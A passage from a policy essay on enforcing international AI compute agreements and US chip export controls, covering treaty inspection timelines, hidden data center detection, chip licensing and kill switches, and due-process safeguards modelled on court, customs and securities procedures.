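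Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable unless both countries take part, and the countries may refuse to join without a veto. Each country would receive all of the technical staff's data and could keep using its own spies and satellites. The accuser would therefore still have some evidence after a veto, and using the veto would itself look suspicious.

A major power could easily block an inspection, which would leave the accuser few peaceful ways to get an answer. The draft treaty lets any member take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the other members agree not to retaliate if an action meets the treaty's conditions. The accuser should first try sanctions and diplomacy, except in an emergency. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a council member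 that launched an attack could veto any finding against itself, which would make a mistaken attack hard to correct.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest several steps between asking a question and imposing a full penalty. When the evidence is ambiguous, the investigating side could:

1. ask for clarification
2. investigate the suspicious site or people more closely, for example by checking more chips or interviewing more staff
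3. use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows
4. demand that the suspect turn off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues
5. impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability

The cost of a pause depends on how many chips it covers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, turning off a site with 10,000 of them would cost about $480,000 a day, which a government could easily repay if the suspicion proved false. Turning off all of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would cost about $1 billion a day at the same price, plus the harm to everyone who relied on them.

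Partial penalties are harder to defend than a pause. They are meant to stop a country from breaking the rules through many small acts, each too ambiguous to justify a full penalty. But if investigators are only 20% sure of guilt each time, four out of five of those penalties will fall on innocent countries. A pause can end when the facts are clear, and it doesn't require anyone to declare the suspect guilty.

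### How soon anyone would notice

All of these steps begin with a sign of a possible violation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and concluded that hidden data centers are the hardest part of the problem. Outsiders can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. At one-tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

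One program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none of the smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure rests largely on that single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than the program was, but a government trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find than those in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

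They consider whether investigators could find a site, but not how many days it would take. They also leave open how governments should respond once investigators find one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government could spread one training run across several smaller sites, so finding one site might not reveal much about the whole run. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Most of the technical methods they describe need years of research, but they think physical inspections could often be used instead. Relying on inspections would make a quick agreement possible, but it would also give rivals more access to each other's data centers.

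### A twelve-day procedure against a hidden training run

Suppose a satellite photograph shows unexplained cooling equipment on the first day of a secret training run. The accuser follows the draft treaty, and nobody uses a veto. The inspection takes as long as the chemical treaty allows.

| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect answers the accuser's question | 5 | Draft treaty |
| The council discusses the answer and approves an inspection | 2 | Assumption |
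| The suspect opens the site | 1 | Draft treaty |
| Inspectors examine it | 3.5 | Chemical treaty |
| The council orders a pause and the operator turns off the chips | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Total | 12 | |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, if the chips used low-precision arithmetic and ran at half their maximum speed. If larger clusters were equally efficient, a run would take this long:

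| Hidden H100s | Run at the 10^24 limit | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The procedure would be too slow to stop a run just over the limit at any site large enough to find easily. Inspectors would get in almost a week after a run on 10,000 chips had finished. They could interrupt a run on 100 chips, but would probably never have noticed it. Even a pause on the first day would come when the 10,000-chip run was already about 86% complete.

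The procedure works much better against the larger run, which would be only about 10% complete after 12 days with 10,000 chips. Investigators would still have several months to stop it. The larger run also matters more, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so finishing one run slightly above it might do little harm.

That margin could shrink quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a result that once took 117 days would take 13. They propose restricting AI research partly for this reason. The margin would also shrink if analysts needed a month to notice the cooling equipment, because the pause would then come on day 42 instead of day 12.

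### Chips that stop without permission

Some proposals would avoid most of this delay by building enforcement into the chip. In one version, called offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital license, which might allow a week of use. Before the week ends, the owner must get a new license with a signature that the chip can check. If the licensing authority refuses, the chip stops working when the old license expires, even if nobody knows where the chip is.

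Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include either this kind of licensing or a "kill switch" that disables chips on command. Scher and colleagues would let their council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how a country was using them. They also discuss giving the United States and China switches to shut off each other's clusters permanently, but leave that out of the draft.

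The main advantage is that the authority doesn't have to find a hidden data center or persuade a hostile government to open it. With weekly licenses, refusing to renew would stop the chips after three and a half days on average and seven at most. The chips could also start again once the suspicion was resolved, so a mistaken refusal would be much easier to undo than a mistaken airstrike. A country that expected its hidden chips to stop working would have less reason to cheat.

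The authority would still need to know when to refuse a license. A dishonest owner could claim a chip was in an approved data center, so the license would have to depend on a location check or an inspection. Existing chips would need new hardware or software, and a country could make its own chips without the lock. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in under two years, but it would have to withstand attacks by governments.

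Errors could also be much more numerous than in ordinary enforcement. Suppose 10,000 data centers renew their licenses every week, and the system wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. It would shut down 10 compliant data centers a week, or about 520 a year. By comparison, BIS issued two new temporary denial orders in fiscal year 2025.

A failure at the licensing authority would also stop chips whose owners were not suspected of anything. If licenses lasted a week, renewals were spread evenly, and owners waited until the last moment to renew, a two-day outage would stop about 29% of all licensed chips. Monthly licenses would reduce that to about 7%, but a hidden training run could continue for up to 30 days after the authority decided to refuse renewal. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could do even more damage.

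An owner might not know whether its chips stopped because of a software error, a lost message or a decision to punish it. A temporary denial order at least includes a name, a date and published reasons. An automatic refusal might leave the owner nothing to appeal unless the designers had required the system to record who refused and why. Years before the first dispute, engineers would have to decide matters such as what the system records, how long a license lasts and whether the owner gets a warning. A court or treaty council that later found the design unfair might be unable to change chips already in use.

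Abuse is a serious risk when a rival controls chip licenses. The United States has already suspended one export rule as part of a trade truce, so other countries could reasonably fear that it would use the licenses as a bargaining tool. With permanent kill switches, each side might also be tempted to use its switch first in a crisis.

Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The effect depends on whether chips keep running when the parties disagree. If the United States and China must both sign each renewal of permission to run the chips, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If a shutdown needs both signatures, the suspect can block it. A majority vote among several neutral countries would avoid both problems, but the two powers would have to trust those countries with much of their economies.

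A milder automatic measure could reduce the harm from mistakes. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not efficiently be used with other groups for a large training run. If an expired license triggered this limit, a hospital could keep using its AI system while officials investigated the data center that ran it.

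Inspectors at a monitored site may not need special chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can cut the power to the whole building, and an inspector on site can listen to the operator's explanation first. Automatic licensing is most useful for chips that inspectors can't reach, but the owners of those chips also have the most time to try to get around the licensing.

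## Designing a procedure that acts first and reviews soon after

Officials in many fields have to act before they have proof. Judges freeze property, customs officers demand deposits from suspected duty evaders, and securities regulators halt trading in a stock. Their procedures differ mainly in how soon someone has to review the first decision.

### Procedures from other fields

| Procedure | Trigger | Time limit | Who reviews it |
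|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order (US federal courts) | Sworn facts showing irreparable harm before the other side can be heard | 14 days, extendable for up to 14 more | A judge, at the earliest possible hearing |
| Interim measures against duty evasion (US customs) | Reasonable suspicion, within 90 days of opening an investigation | Until the final decision, normally by day 300 | Customs officials, then a court |
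| Trading suspension (US securities regulator) | The regulator's opinion that investors need protection | 10 business days | The regulator, then a court |
| Special advocates (UK courts) | Evidence too secret to show the person it concerns | None | A judge, after a security-cleared lawyer has challenged the evidence |

Restraining orders have the tightest limits. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders*, which closely follows the rule for other federal courts, a lawyer who wants an order without notice must explain why notice should not be required. The target can then give two days' notice and ask the judge to lift the order. If the applicant does not pursue its case at the hearing, the judge must end the order. The applicant also posts security to cover the target's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt.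 Federal courts do not appear to publish a regular count of mistaken orders.

The customs procedure is the closest to export enforcement, because it often deals with goods sent through third countries under false papers. *Circumvention, Evasion, and Enforcement of Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Orders*, by Dunn, Shookman and colleagues, describes how US Customs investigates importers accused of evading special duties on underpriced or subsidized goods. If officials have a reasonable suspicion by day 90, they must postpone the final calculation of duties and can demand extra security. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024) allows officials to keep the investigation secret from the importer until just after day 90. The interim measures stay in place until the final decision, so an innocent importer can end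 up paying deposits for seven months.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Enhance its Monitoring and Tracking* (2024) gives the outcomes of 278 allegations from fiscal years 2019 and 2020. Accusers withdrew 124, and 67 did not qualify. Customs found evasion in 83 of the other 87 and cleared the importer in four. Officials may have chosen their cases well, or they may have been reluctant to admit that months of deposits were a mistake. Internal reviewers reversed only two of the 37 findings they had ruled on by October 2023. Three of the 14 completed court challenges ended in a reversal, each time because Customs changed its own decision. Another eight were still pending, at least three years after the original allegations. The numbers are small, but having to defend a finding in court may have made officials look harder at it.

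Two judges have recently objected to how late importers hear of these investigations. In *Superior Commercial Solutions, LLC v. United States* (Choe-Groves, 2025), an importer of quartz countertops learned it was under investigation 140 days after a competitor accused it. Customs also told it then that it faced deposits of 371% of the goods' value. Choe-Groves held that the importer should have had a chance to respond before the demand took effect. But she upheld the finding of evasion, partly because the importer's Vietnamese suppliers had made false statements and withdrawn their consent to inspections.

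In the other case, a golf cart importer faced deposits of 519% and showed that they would probably bankrupt it within a month. Customs had relied mainly on answers the company gave before the investigation opened, and had not let it add to them. In *ICON EV LLC v. United States*, Restani (2026) blocked the deposits 11 days after the company sued. She kept the final duty calculation on hold, so Customs could still collect the money if it proved evasion. She also delayed her order by six days so that officials could hold a hearing first. Restani noted in a later opinion that the injunction was still in force on August 10. Justia's *ICON EV LLC v. US* (2026) lists an appeal filed in May, so a higher court could still change the rule.

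The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, but it once got around this limit and kept a stock suspended for over a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. According to the legal archive Oyez, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC cannot extend a suspension past the first ten days without additional circumstances that justify it.

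Private companies can prolong a temporary suspension after the official order expires. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports that, beginning in September 2025, the SEC suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia over suspected manipulation of their shares. In nearly every case, the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq then stopped trading indefinitely. Some of the companies may have done nothing wrong, since unknown people on social media had promoted the shares. Suppliers could similarly keep a chip company on their "no sell" lists after an official order expired.

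The British system checks the quality of secret evidence but sets no deadline. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, had to be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions.

### Tools for limiting mistakes

An automatic expiry date reduces the harm from wrongful orders that nobody gets around to lifting. It does not slow the first order, though renewals take staff time. The rule from *Sloan* would be too strict for chips, because strong evidence is still strong after ten days.

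Officials could instead meet a higher standard of proof at each renewal. The customs procedure appears to work this way. An allegation must "reasonably suggest" evasion for officials to open a case, they need "reasonable suspicion" for interim measures, and the final decision requires "substantial evidence." But Restani wrote that the difference between the first two standards is unclear. Substantial evidence is also only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which can fall short of showing that evasion was more likely than not. Requiring something specific at each renewal, such as a second independent source, would be clearer. But officials may then have to release a real violator when evidence from abroad arrives late.

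A reviewer from outside the enforcing agency is more likely than a colleague of the investigators to notice a weak case. The reviewer could also reduce missed violations if other departments could appeal when the agency refused to act. How much this review slows enforcement depends on whether anyone is on call. A duty judge can read a short file overnight, but the appeal De Geetere filed in February 2026 took 12 weeks to reach a judge.

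Summaries of secret evidence let a company correct mistakes that only it would recognize. An informant's report might become one sentence: "We believe that a company in Shenzhen controls this account." Clearing that sentence for release should take only hours. But even a one-sentence summary can expose a source if only two people knew the fact. In those cases a special advocate is the next best choice, if the government has already given enough lawyers security clearance.

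Narrow orders do less harm to innocent companies, which is why Restani blocked only the measures that threatened to bankrupt the importer. But officials need time to identify the right shipment or account, and a smuggler may have others they don't know about. Exemptions for bystanders can also miss violators, who may pose as exempt customers. Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials can save time by drafting standard exemptions in advance for hospitals, existing customers with verified identities, and the company's own safety staff.

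Compensating a company that was stopped by mistake does not delay the first order, and it repairs some of the harm that a later release cannot. Officials do not post security, so unlike private applicants for restraining orders, they do not have to consider what a mistake would cost. If compensation came out of BIS's own budget, agents might hesitate to stop real smugglers, so a separate fund would be better. BIS should also issue a public correction, which costs almost nothing, and send it to the suppliers and freight companies that received the original warning. Otherwise, they may keep refusing the company's orders.

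Publishing counts of reversals does not slow enforcement, and it helps reveal both wrongful actions and missed violations if the counts include cases officials declined to pursue. The customs figures are a useful model, but they have one large gap. Nearly 45% of the allegations were withdrawn, and the totals do not show how many of those importers were innocent.

### A 90-day schedule for a suspected data center

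Suppose a Chinese company is secretly renting 1,500 Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data center through a reseller, about twice what the remote access rule allows without a license. Another 1,000 chips are at an American airport, awaiting shipment to the same site.

If the suspicion is true, each day of use does $1 million of harm. If it is false, stopping all 2,500 chips costs the data center $120,000 a day in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour. By the threshold formula, officials should act if they are more than 11% sure. The threshold rises if the stop lasts long enough to increase the daily cost. After two weeks, other customers begin to leave, which raises the cost to $400,000 a day and the threshold to 29%. After about six weeks, the data center can no longer repay its lenders, which raises the cost to $1 million a day and the threshold to 50%.

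| Day | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A former employee of the reseller sends BIS invoices that name the Chinese company | None, but BIS records the date, which starts the clock |
| 1 | A senior official outside the investigation signs a 14-day order. It holds the 1,000 new chips and cuts off parts and support unless the data center suspends the reseller's account and preserves its logs. The data center gets written reasons the same day | At least 11%, with specific facts, such as sales records showing that the reseller does rent 1,500 chips there |
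| 3 | The data center can ask an outside reviewer to lift the order immediately | An obvious mistake, such as the wrong company |
| 7 | The reviewer hears both sides by video | Still at least 11% after the data center's reply |
| 15 | The order ends unless the reviewer extends it for 30 days | At least 29%, from two independent sources |
| 45 | The order ends unless the reviewer extends it to day 90 | More likely than not, on the documents |
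| 90 | BIS makes a final decision, which the data center can challenge in court | More likely than not, after an inspection and a full reply. Otherwise BIS lifts the order and publishes a correction |

The former employee may have a grudge, so officials are only 15% sure on day 1. Waiting for the day 7 hearing would allow six more days of use, at an expected cost of $900,000 (15% of $6 million). Acting first has an expected cost of about $610,000 (85% of six days' lost rent), so they should sign the order.

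Suppose the invoices name a Singapore company that happens to share the Chinese company's name. The data center brings registration papers and bank records to the hearing, and the reviewer lifts the order. The mistake has cost $720,000. Under a temporary denial order, the data center would have had to wait for a hearing near the end of 180 days. At these rates, it would have lost about $150 million and probably closed.

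In 100 cases like this one, 85 of the data centers would be innocent. Paying them back for six days of lost rent would cost about $61 million, more than BIS's extra enforcement money for fiscal year 2026, which was $44 million. Congress might therefore pay only for the days after day 15, when the harm grows fastest and officials have had time to check their evidence.

A deadline does little if officials control when the clock starts or can stop it. Customs has 15 business days to open an investigation after "receiving" an allegation, but its rules counted from the day it acknowledged receipt. In the countertop case, it took four weeks to acknowledge the allegation and opened the investigation about a month after the legal deadline. Choe-Groves held that the clock starts when the allegation arrives. Dunn and colleagues explain that Customs can also stop the clock by asking the Commerce Department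 whether the duties cover a product. The data center schedule therefore starts the clock when the tip arrives and does not stop it for questions to another agency.

### If suspects use the delay to move goods

Enforcement officials have good reason to distrust any procedure that gives a suspect time. Chips can cross a border in an afternoon. In the Supermicro case, the conspirators allegedly used the time between inspections to set up replicas of missing servers. In the golf cart case, government lawyers argued that early notice would let importers hide evidence and change their practices.

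Restani was not persuaded, because the company's incomplete answers to early questions had helped the government's case. The countertop importer said it stopped importing the goods as soon as it learned of the investigation, which is what Customs would have wanted. But these importers had American businesses to protect, and Customs could still bill them for duties later, whereas it can't bill a smuggler for chips that have already reached Shenzhen. So even if officials should always hold a hearing first in cases like the countertop importer's, requiring this in export control would be a mistake.

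The objection is much weaker when the goods are already on hold. In the schedule, the data center learns of the case only after the 1,000 chips are secure. If it asks for more time, the order stays in force until it is ready, so it gains nothing by stalling.

The Chinese company could still rent chips elsewhere, or copy a partly trained model before the data center suspends the account. If disclosing the reasons would alert other members of a network, the reviewer could let officials withhold them for up to three days, as long as the day 7 hearing still took place.

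Officials can also miss deadlines. Releasing the chips automatically when they do would punish the public for the delay. In the countertop case, Choe-Groves found a compromise. Customs could still investigate, but it could not collect the special duties on goods that arrived after the date when it should have opened the case. For chips, the government could pay the data center for each day of delay while the reviewer decided whether to keep the hold.

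### What would need to change in US law

BIS wrote the detailed rules for temporary denial orders, so it could probably add an early hearing, a rising standard of proof and a public correction without Congress. Compensation would need a new law, as would ordinary court review of the evidence, which ECRA excludes.

The bills closest to passing would mainly give officials more information. The tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act could alert them to diversion months earlier, but would not give a wrongly suspected company a faster hearing. The proposals for time limits and outside review that followed the Anthropic shutdown came from think tanks and concern AI models, not chips.

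Congress has already begun to require published counts. Since August 2025, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act has required Commerce to report each year on license applications for exports to listed companies in China and other embargoed countries. A short amendment could extend the report to cover every temporary denial order and is-informed letter, how long each lasted, and whether investigators eventually found a violation.
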